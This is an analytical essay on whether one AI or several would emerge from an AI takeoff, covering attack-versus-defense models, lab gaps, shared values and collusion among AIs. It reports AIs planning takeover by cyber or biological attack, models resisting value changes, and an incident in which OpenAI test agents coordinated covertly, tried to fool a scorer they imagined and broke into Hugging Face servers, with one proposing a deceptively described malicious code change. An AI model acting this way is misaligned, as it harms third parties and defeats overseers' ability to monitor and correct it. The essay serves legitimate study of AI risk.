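The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe mostly takes years, because companies have to reorganize and governments have to change how they raise money. In Critch's fastest story, much of this happens in little more than a year. Automated trading organizations appear in the first month and have deals with almost every major company by day 150. They win people over with free houses. Early in the second year, three of them start to cover the Earth with factories, each of which builds five more a day. The three divide the planet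 among themselves to avoid a fight, and humans again die out without any AI winning.

The speed of selection through growth depends on how often wealth doubles. In the first row of the table, the AIs that reinvest everything double their wealth about 33 times before the caring group's share falls below 10 percent. That would take about five centuries at the world economy's current doubling time, which Hanson puts at about fifteen years. If the economy doubled every two weeks, as he suggests it might one day, it would take about fifteen months. A takeoff lasting only a few weeks would end long before then, so this kind of selection would mainly affect the world after the takeoff.

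## Whether a small lead would become permanent

Rival AIs can restrain one another, or go to war, only if the first powerful AI does not immediately defeat the rest. The disagreement about how much the number of AIs matters therefore starts with whether a lead of days or months could become lasting control. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modeled this question.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Suppose one AI begins its takeoff and a second begins some time later. Either might eventually get in the other's way, so the first prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defense. In this model, an attack is any action that permanently disempowers an AI with no defense in place, and a finished defense always works. "Takeoff" has a narrower meaning than usual here. An AI's takeoff ends once it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defense, which may be well before superintelligence.

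Four lengths of time describe the contest:

- T, the takeoff time, which is the same for both AIs
- L, the lag time between the start of the first takeoff and the start of the second
- A, the time an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack
- D, the time it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defense

Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the first AI can attack at time T + A, and the second has its defense ready at time L + T + D. The first AI wins if

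T + A < L + T + D.

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

A < L + D.

Suppose takeoff lasts 90 days, the second AI is 10 days behind the first, an attack takes 20 days and a defense takes 15. The first AI attacks on day 110, five days before the second AI's defense is ready, and wins. If takeoff lasts only 9 days, the attack comes on day 29, still five days before the defense is ready. But if the second AI is 3 days behind instead of 10, it finishes its defense two days before the attack, and both survive.

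The inequality favors the attacker. Being able to defend as quickly as the other can attack is not enough for the second AI, because it also has to make up the lag. The first AI is certain to win if a defense takes longer than an attack, whatever the lag, and also if the lag alone is longer than an attack. These two conditions cover four of the six possible orders of the three times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give sample probabilities for someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days, and a defense that takes about half as long as an attack:

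| Order, from longest to shortest | Result | Sample probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defense | First AI wins | 0.70 |
| Lag, defense, attack | First AI wins | 0.20 |
| Defense, attack, lag | First AI wins | 0.01 |
| Defense, lag, attack | First AI wins | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defense | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| Attack, defense, lag | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

The probabilities in the first four rows add up to 0.92. The chance of a single winner is at least that high, because the first AI can also win in the last two rows. For example, if an attack takes 10 days, the lag is 6 days and a defense takes 5 days, the attack is ready one day before the defense. The 0.92 is an illustration, not a forecast, and 0.90 of it comes from the two rows in which the lag is the longest of the three times. Someone who expected a lag of a few days would get a very different answer.

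A second method treats the lag (L), the defense time (D) and the attack time (A) as normally distributed (following a bell curve) and calculates the chance that L + D − A is above zero. In one example, the lag averages 60 with a standard deviation of 3, while an attack averages 6 and a defense 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. L + D − A then averages 57 with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so a single winner is practically certain. In the other example, the lag averages 15 and an attack 30, each with a standard deviation of 3, and the defense stays the same. L + D − A then averages −12 with a standard deviation of about 4.4, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.003. That chance would rise to one half if the lag averaged 27, and to 0.997 if it averaged 39. When the three times are known this precisely, a fairly small change in the lag determines whether a single winner is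 likely.

### Whether attack is quicker than defense

Drawing on computer security, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that a defense will take longer than an attack. Suppose a system has 100 hidden flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The defender blocks the attack only if both found the same flaw, a 1 in 100 chance. With much more effort on both sides, the defender can gain the advantage. If the defender has fixed 99 of the flaws and the attacker has found ten at random, the attack works only if the remaining flaw is among those ten, a 1 in 10 chance.

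Defenders also have to get their fixes installed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and that OpenAI offers the model only to approved security customers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend a similar measure, in which engineers find and fix flaws before takeoff so that a lagging AI needs less time to defend itself.

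Breaking into a rival's computers may not disempower it permanently. A laboratory that keeps a copy of its AI disconnected from any network can use that copy to restart the AI after a break-in. To prevent this, an attacker would have to find the copy or disable the people and data centers that could run it, which could take much longer than finding a software flaw.

### How speed comes back in

Bostrom and Yudkowsky think a faster takeoff makes a given lead more decisive, but in this model takeoff time has no effect. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge the conflict with Bostrom in a footnote. The model gives this result only because of its assumptions, and speed matters again when they are relaxed.

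Takeoff length cancels out only if both takeoffs last equally long. If the first lasts T₁ and the second T₂, the first AI wins when A < L + D + (T₂ − T₁), so a slower second takeoff has the same effect as a longer lag. Since safety work can slow a project down, a careful leader could be overtaken. If its takeoff lasts 60 days, and a careless project starts 10 days later but needs only 40, the careless project finishes 10 days ahead. A short takeoff is more likely to preserve the order in which the projects started, because the same percentage difference in length amounts to fewer days. A second takeoff that is 10 percent shorter than the first gains 30 days if the first lasts 300, enough to cancel a month's lead, but only one day if the first lasts ten.

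A fixed lag also matters more when AIs work faster. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50, and the second AI is 40 days behind. Both AIs survive, because the lag and the defense total 90 days, less than the attack takes. If both AIs work ten times faster, the attack takes 10 days and the defense 5, but the lag is still 40 days if it comes from when two companies started their projects. The first AI then wins easily. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting AIs' access to resources, which would have the opposite effect. In their example, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defense takes 50, and the lag is 51, so the first AI just wins. If scarcity makes attack and defense each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 while the defense and lag total 126, and both AIs survive.

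Finally, a finished defense holds in this model even against an attacker a thousand times as capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that the shape of the takeoff would matter again if the outcome depended on relative ability. One formula they mention gives the leader's chance of winning as C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m), where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower spend on the conflict, and m sets how much an advantage counts. With m = 1, twice the follower's power gives the leader a 67 percent chance, and 128 times as much gives it 99 percent. If ability counts in the same way, a seven-day lead would bring the first advantage if ability doubled weekly and the second if it doubled daily. Bostrom's claim therefore fits a conflict in which strength wears down any defense, whereas in the model an attacker either can or cannot get through.

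### What changes when the AIs can choose

In the simplest version, the first AI always attacks. Later versions let it compare the likely results. Suppose victory is worth 100 to it, leaving the second AI alone is worth 60, and a failed attack is worth 0. It then does best to attack only if its chance of winning is above 60 percent. If failure would do it little harm, so that a failed attack is worth 50, it does best to attack whenever that chance is above 20 percent.

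The second AI's choice is easier, because a successful attack is about as bad for it whether or not it tried to defend itself. It should therefore defend even if the defense will probably come too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that first AIs will almost always attack and second AIs will almost always defend, unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as the loss of trade. They also want AIs to have goals that total control would hardly advance. If such goals made leaving the rival alone worth 95 in the example, and failure were worth 0, the first AI would need a 95 percent chance of winning for an attack to be worthwhile.

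The second AI could also try to attack. It would win only if a defense took longer than the lag and an attack combined (L + A < D), and only if the first AI did not attack before then. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect this to be rare. They also expect the leader not to build a defense, since a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defense. That second expectation seems to depend on their assumption that the AIs meet only once. If the conflict continued, a leader that had spent all its time on a failed attack would have no defense against a rival that now had a strong reason to strike back.

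An AI that does not know whether it is ahead has more reason for caution. It may be certain that the gap with its rival is six months but only 50 percent confident that it is ahead. If it is behind, preparing an attack could leave it undefended when the rival strikes. Secrecy between companies lengthens the lead by making discoveries harder to copy, but it also makes the leader less sure that it is ahead, which gives it less reason to attack.

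Having more rivals helps as well, because the leader has to defeat them all to become the single winner. If it has a 90 percent chance of defeating each rival, and the chances are independent, its chance of defeating them all is 59 percent with five rivals and 35 percent with ten. The chances would not be independent if all the rivals ran the same vulnerable software, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count variety among AIs as a protection.

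All these versions rule out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the second AI has no reason to make concessions, because the first would still gain by attacking after receiving them. This obstacle disappears if AIs can bind themselves to agreements, though they might then act as a single agent. A commenter on the draft expected more realistic models to favor the leader, which could use its information and resources in many ways besides a single all-out attack.

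### How far apart the leading projects are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174, as Bogaart and colleagues report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, matched that score, according to Zvi in the weekly newsletter *AI #195*. The previous generation's scores were almost as close, at 166 for OpenAI's model and 164 for Anthropic's, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress.

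The lead also changes hands. On another combined measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it passed in November from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to Fable 5.2, with GPT-6.2 Astra three points behind. Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that this gap exists only when Fable 5.2 runs at its most expensive setting, and that the top models tie when it runs one setting lower.

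A tie on a combined score can hide a real difference, though. Epoch also tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning a research project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both averaged 65 percent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Even so, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A third test reversed the order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of tasks that includes work on recursive self-improvement, but calls it bad at software engineering.

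An AI can also lead on price. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its model outperformed Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work, for about 5 percent of the estimated cost per task. If the same cost difference held for AI research, a company could do about twenty times as many tasks with the same budget. Between two equally able AIs, that could matter more than a few weeks' lead.

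Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail by more. The best come from Chinese companies and are some months behind, though the gap varies by task. In July 2026 figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 53 on engineering tasks, just behind two closed models that scored 55 but did not lead. On strategy and operations, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leading closed one.

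All these figures describe released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. Companies also choose when to release, so two launches eight days apart may mean that the projects are eight days apart, or that one company had a finished model and waited for the other's announcement.

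In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the first AI can win even if its attack takes longer than the rival's defense, by up to seven weeks if the lag is seven weeks, or up to eight days if the lag is eight days. With gaps like those between the leading companies, the relative speed of attack and defense would affect the outcome more than the lag, unless attack and defense both take only days.

### What narrows the gaps and what widens them

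Publication has narrowed many gaps between laboratories. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Most laboratories buy chips from the same few suppliers, so a better chip usually helps several laboratories at about the same time.

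Seeing that something is possible can help a rival even without the details. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods mostly secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published a description of its training.

A company can catch up more directly through distillation, which means collecting a rival model's answers and training its own model to imitate them. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Leading companies try to prevent it. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation with that release. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* describes a filter that passes suspicious requests to a weaker model. Not releasing the model at all is a more thorough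 defense, because rivals then can't collect its answers.

Most of these channels take weeks or months to work, though stolen files would spread faster. The slower channels can keep laboratories level with each other while AI improves over years, but a two-week takeoff would be over before a researcher who left one laboratory had started work at another.

American export controls restrict China's purchases of AI chips, which widens the gap between the two countries but not between one American company and another. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. They also find that the amount added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If it had always grown that fast, about 60 percent of all the capacity ever installed would be less than a year old, so a country cut off from new chips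 would fall behind quickly.

AI-run research could widen a small lead. Suppose two laboratories are a month apart, and the leader's AI doubles the speed of its research while the follower's speed stays the same. In six months the leader makes twelve months' worth of progress and the follower six, so the lead grows from one month to seven. If the follower's AI is nearly as good, its research speeds up almost as much, and the lead grows little. How much the lead grows therefore depends on how much more a slightly better AI speeds up research than a slightly worse one does.

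### How fast AI-run research might go

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The computing power available for running AIs grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each year a unit of it does about ten times as much work at a given level of ability, so the number of AIs can grow about 25-fold a year. If AI research effort equaled human research effort one year and both trends continued, the two combined would be about 13 times as large the next year. The paper argues that growth this fast would bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

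That would transform the world, but it would not make a short lead decisive. Research effort that grows 25-fold a year doubles about every eleven weeks. At that rate, a project seven days ahead would have about 6 percent more research effort than its rival, and one two months ahead would have about 70 percent more. Growth would have to be much faster for a one-week lead to create a large gap. According to the paper, it might be, because the 25-fold figure counts only the growing number of AIs and not improvements in their intelligence.

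Some recent evidence points to faster growth. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its successive base models predict text, which Zvi describes in *AI #196* as a proposed measure for pacing AI development. The evaluation group METR calculated from this record that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. However, the record covers only one company, and better prediction does not translate directly into better research. OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" level on its scale for AI self-improvement. Linford reports that evaluators say Anthropic's pace has doubled.

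Forecasters still disagree widely. Every contributor to a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. In a debate the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, found that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Takeoff speed is one of the disagreements it examines.

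Neither this evidence nor the ties between released models come from a laboratory where AI does most of the research. The ties show that several companies can keep pace while people do much of the work and rivals can study each product, but not what happens once each laboratory's progress depends mainly on its own best AI, which outsiders cannot use. Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump is how much AI speeds up AI research. They want laboratories to measure this in a standard way, but expect them to be reluctant to share the results with competitors and regulators.

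### Millidge's case for several AIs

Millidge thinks these conditions weakly favor several AIs. He argues that a small lead can become decisive only if an AI's ability doubles in much less time than its lead over its closest competitor. Training a new model now takes about three to six months, so a laboratory two months ahead would not finish one training run before its rival reached the level it has now.

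He also expects less-than-proportional returns on self-improvement. Developers have to keep multiplying the resources they put into training to get equal steps of improvement. Research inputs have grown very fast, while algorithms seem to have improved at a roughly constant rate. Whether returns are proportional determines what happens to a lead, even if the follower always stays exactly one month behind:

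- **Less than proportional.** Suppose ability grows with the square of time. After two months the leader is four times as able as the follower (4 against 1). After twelve months it is 1.19 times as able (144 against 121), and after five years 1.03 times.
- **Proportional.** Growth is exponential, and the leader stays ahead by the same factor.
- **More than proportional.** Suppose ability is inversely proportional to the time left before some date at which it would become infinite. When the leader has 30 days left, the follower has 60, so the leader is twice as able. When the leader has one day left, the follower has 31, and the leader is 31 times as able.

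Nothing becomes infinite in practice, so in the last case the outcome depends on how far growth gets before it hits a physical limit. Millidge expects power and hardware to limit growth early, since data centers take months or years to build.

He recognizes several weaknesses in this argument. Computer chips improved exponentially for decades although, as far as he knows, spending on them did not grow as fast. An AI might learn new skills as it works, without waiting for a new training run, and its makers can improve the software around a model in days. His estimate may also rely too much on how AI companies operate now. His argument depends mainly on the three-to-six-month cycle, and if an AI could instead double its ability in a week without retraining, two months would be a very long lead.

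The leader would also have to turn its ability into control before the others caught up. Millidge thinks a cyberattack on rival laboratories would be the quickest way, and suspects a superintelligence would be very good at it. A biological attack on their staff might take weeks to months. Winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would probably take longer than the gap between close competitors (in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, the attack time would exceed the lag), so a single winner would probably need a faster method.

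A leader that doesn't win quickly might still win slowly by growing faster than everyone else. Millidge compares this to strategy games in which players build empires. The largest empire has the most land and science, so it grows fastest. It usually wins against computer opponents, but human opponents see this coming and unite against it. A leader with 30 percent of the world's power could beat any one of four rivals with 17.5 percent each, but not two of them together.

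Such a coalition has to form early. If the leader doubled its power twice while the rivals' power stayed the same, it would have 120 units against their combined 70. The rivals would also have to trust one another and share the burden, and each might prefer to let the others do the fighting. Millidge thinks AIs that understood the danger would form a coalition in time unless growth were extremely fast, and that the result could be a lasting balance between a few AIs.

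He adds that safeguards such as secure networks and defenses against disease make it harder for a misaligned AI to take over, but also harder for an aligned AI to stop misaligned rivals. He also points out that the close race between today's laboratories is no evidence against a single winner, because people who expect one AI to take everything also expect companies to race to build it.

Millidge thinks a lead could still become permanent much later, in space, where settled regions would be hard to conquer. If one AI kept the others from launching probes, it could end up with nearly all the resources of the universe while its rivals survived on Earth. It would have to keep blocking them for thousands or even millions of years, until its own settlements were secure.

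## Whether AIs built at the same time would share values and side with one another

If five companies' AIs come out of the takeoff roughly level, with none far enough ahead to defeat the others, humans could still face something close to a single AI. The five might all have the same values, or they might act together despite having different ones. Shared values and cooperation don't always go together. Two AIs that each want to rule the world are enemies because they have the same ambition. An AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples have different goals, but they might prefer to divide the world's steel rather than fight over it.

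AIs can also all be misaligned without sharing goals. If five companies use the same flawed training method, they may get five misaligned AIs that each want something different. None would side with humans, but they would have no particular reason to trust one another either. Correlated alignment therefore makes it less likely that at least one AI will be aligned, but it doesn't settle whether the AIs would restrain one another.

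### Why AIs might turn out alike

Companies that build AI at the same time train on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, choose similar network designs, and shape their models' behavior with similar kinds of feedback. Published research, staff moving between companies, and distillation (training one model to imitate another's answers) help laboratories keep up with one another, and they also make the models more alike. A model distilled from a rival may pick up the rival's preferences along with its skills.

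The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020, mostly on economic grounds, that the AIs in use during a takeoff would probably be similar, above all in how well aligned they were. Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so a company that has trained one can run many copies, and most other organizations will find it cheaper to rent that AI than to train their own. A government that distrusts a foreign AI may still train its own, but a failed training run is so expensive that copying a method that has already worked is safest. AIs will also help to build their successors and may pass on whatever alignment they have. More reckless groups will be able to train AIs once costs fall, but Hubinger expected those AIs to be too far behind the best ones by then to threaten humanity's survival.

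If he is right, aligned and misaligned AIs will seldom exist at the same time, so humans can't count on aligned AIs to protect them from misaligned ones. Misaligned AIs could also wait and turn on humans together, and humans would then miss the warning they might have had if one AI had tried too early. The alignment of the first advanced AI would be critical even in a slow takeoff with many companies, because later AIs would probably resemble it.

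One critic replied that companies may share algorithms but fine-tune their models (train them further for particular purposes) on very different data, and that alignment may depend heavily on the fine-tuning. Another expected variety as long as nobody knows how to align an AI, because people try new things when the old ones keep failing. Hubinger answered that once an AI is general enough, fine-tuning only determines which task it does and does not change its ultimate goals.

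Later research counts against that answer. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned in unrelated areas (cited in Affonso, 2026, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*). A company could therefore copy nearly everything from a rival and still, even by accident, end up with an AI that has quite different values.

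Hubinger's economic reasoning has only partly held up. Most businesses rent their AI, and each leading model runs as a very large number of copies. But several companies have trained models that are close to the best, so the argument now depends on how alike those few models are.

### How alike current models are

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed 42 percent of the time, compared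 with about 13 percent expected by chance.

More accurate models agreed more often. In the smaller set, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60 percent agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points. In one odd case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly described a connection between them.

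These figures may overstate how alike the models are. If an answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer, and the study will count that as a shared mistake. This would raise measured agreement most among the best models, the pattern Kim and colleagues found.

Their simulation of a job market doesn't depend on an answer key. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, roughly what five or six firms ranking at random would produce. Some of that agreement may be harmless, since the models may have been right that certain applicants were unqualified.

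Agreement about facts and résumés is weak evidence of shared final goals. Mazeika and colleagues measured preferences more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had models repeatedly choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. More capable models had more similar utility functions, including across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect overlapping training data is the cause.

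People would not endorse all of these preferences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by force, but also less willing to have their values changed. If AIs all value other AIs above people, they have a reason to side with one another. But if every AI puts its own well-being first, their preferences set them against each other, even though those preferences can be described in the same way.

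This evidence comes from hypothetical choices, which are an imperfect guide to what a model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-rated outcome only a little over 60 percent of the time. Developers can also change these preferences. The team retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias.

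Models differ much more in how often they cooperate than in strategic skill. Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games from economics and game theory. The models performed similarly in games that call for coordination or thinking several steps ahead. In games where players can cooperate or take advantage of each other, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso suggests that models get their strategic skill from the text they all train on and their cooperativeness from each developer's later training.

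Affonso also reports that a model's developer predicts its cooperativeness better than its size or generation does, but models from the same developer still vary widely. Cooperation ranged from 39 to 72 percent among Anthropic's models, from 8 to 57 percent among Google's, and from 1.5 to 54 percent among OpenAI's. It fell from 50 to 1.5 percent over a few generations of OpenAI's smallest models, while it rose from 8 to 57 percent in Google's Flash models. A company's next model may therefore differ from its last one as much as from a competitor's.

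Models also differ in how they respond to another player's behavior. Affonso found that five of Anthropic's six models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 often cooperated after the other player had cooperated and rarely after it had defected (taken advantage of them). Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after the other player had defected (22 percent of the time) than after it had cooperated (14 percent), so a rival could exploit it by defecting.

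These gaps count against the idea that AIs of the same period will all behave alike, although cooperating in a game is not the same as being aligned. The AIs could still all fail in the same way later. Every developer is relying on good behavior in training and testing to carry over to AIs far more capable than any person. That may turn out not to work for any of them, in which case the successors of today's most cooperative model may be no safer than those of the least cooperative one. If alignment has a sharp threshold, as Yudkowsky believes, both could be well short of it.

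### Whether they would cooperate

One of Affonso's games was the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 30 points each, and two who always defect earn 10. Three models show how differently AIs handle this kind of game:

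| Share of cooperative choices | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 71.5% | 56% | 1.5% |
| In the last round | 57% | 0% | Below 3% |
| After the other player cooperated | 92.8% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
| After the other player defected | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

The last round matters because nobody can punish a player who defects in it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and then always defected. An AI like that would be a reliable ally only while it expected to need its allies again. Claude Opus 4.6 usually cooperated even in the last round. Affonso thinks this may mean the model values cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may just not have reasoned backward from the end of the game.

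Only 16 models, most of them cheaper ones, played against models from rival developers. The nine strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, such as copying the other player's last move, and only once in each setup. The experiment therefore shows that leading models differ in their willingness to cooperate, but it didn't test how they would behave toward one another.

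Copies of the same model have an extra reason to cooperate. If two copies reason identically, each can expect the other to make the same choice, so cooperating will bring 3 points and defecting 1. If two models are merely similar, and each thinks the other will match its choice with probability q, cooperating brings 3q points on average and defecting brings q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is then better if q is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Similar ways of thinking could lead AIs to cooperate even if their goals conflict. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because neither player's choice causes the other's, and defecting brings more points whatever the other player does.

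Cooperation between AIs isn't always good for people. If the two players are companies that sell the same product, "cooperating" means keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Affonso cites experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs far simpler than language models learned by trial and error to collude, although nobody had programmed them to. The programs didn't need shared values or an explicit agreement, because each only had to learn that undercutting the other wasn't profitable.

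Evidence on whether language models collude without encouragement is thinner. *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of 19 models working in groups, measured collusion in both the models' actions and their messages to each other. When nobody prompted them to collude, larger models tended to do so less in their actions. Models that colluded more in their messages did not clearly collude more in their actions. The correlation was −0.24 without prompting and −0.14 with it, and with only 19 models, neither is distinguishable from zero. One model did collude in its actions without prompting in a larger follow-up, but the researchers had picked it because its effect looked large in the first tests. The audit compares individual models, so it doesn't show whether models from rival companies would collude with each other.

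### The attack on Hugging Face

The most striking case of AIs organizing themselves occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents (AI models that use tools and act on their own) through a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task.

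METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on July 8 an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders in a software store that all the agents used, and that other agents could read the folders' names. It put a request for help in a folder name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

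Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags. But they believed a scoring program would read the records of their work and reject any flag they had not captured through the intended flaw. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer they imagined. One agent did much of the coordinating and handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients passed some of these on to other agents.

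On July 10 an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The next day about 700 agents took part in breaking into its servers, mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but very few held back. At least one concluded that the attack was malicious and stayed out.

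The agents' similarity seems to have helped them organize. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the others ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood messages that seemed too terse for anyone without the context to follow. METR thinks this may be because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. Two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on July 6 when it replaced the software store, and a new set of agents started another within two days.

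Most of the agents also had something to gain. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and one agent's success would not have hurt the others. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. The AI labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. METR's staff did not have time to check these labels in detail.

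Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, in order to learn something useful to the others. One that was hesitating wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." It then tried to put off the experiment for two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Many of these volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances of passing, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which may have contributed.

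All of these agents belonged to one company and had the same goal. The incident shows that AIs can find each other, divide up work and break rules together on a large scale without being told to. METR notes reports of similar improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the behavior is probably not unique to OpenAI's. But cooperation among one company's agents does not show that rivals would cooperate. A harder test would bring together agents from several companies and let each one's success lower the others' scores.

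The investigation also raised the question of whether AIs can be trusted to report on other AIs. METR had more than a thousand very long records to read and gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second copy of Sol then suggested that the first copy might have made the behavior sound too serious.

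METR found no specific sign that the model was lying to protect the others. An unintentional bias could have the same result. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would have given too. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company, so a model from another company is a better monitor. But it would still miss some problems, because models from different companies also share many mistakes.

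### Bargains between AIs with different goals

AIs that share neither values nor a common task could still act together if they made a deal and could rely on each other to keep it. Suppose two AIs compete for 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 30 units, and the stronger AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning the remaining 70, so fighting would bring it 42 units on average and the weaker AI 28. If every unit is worth the same to each AI, a standard bargaining rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 splits the 30 units saved by peace equally, which gives the stronger AI 57 units and the weaker one 43.

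Two AIs could carry out a deal to divide resources by building a new AI together and putting everything they own under its control. They would have to define its goal carefully. Suppose one of them wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and a unit of resources makes equally many of either. If the new AI valued a paperclip at 0.57 and a staple at 0.43, it would make only paperclips, because each unit of resources would produce more value that way. The deal would have to fix the shares of resources, with 57% for paperclips and 43% for staples.

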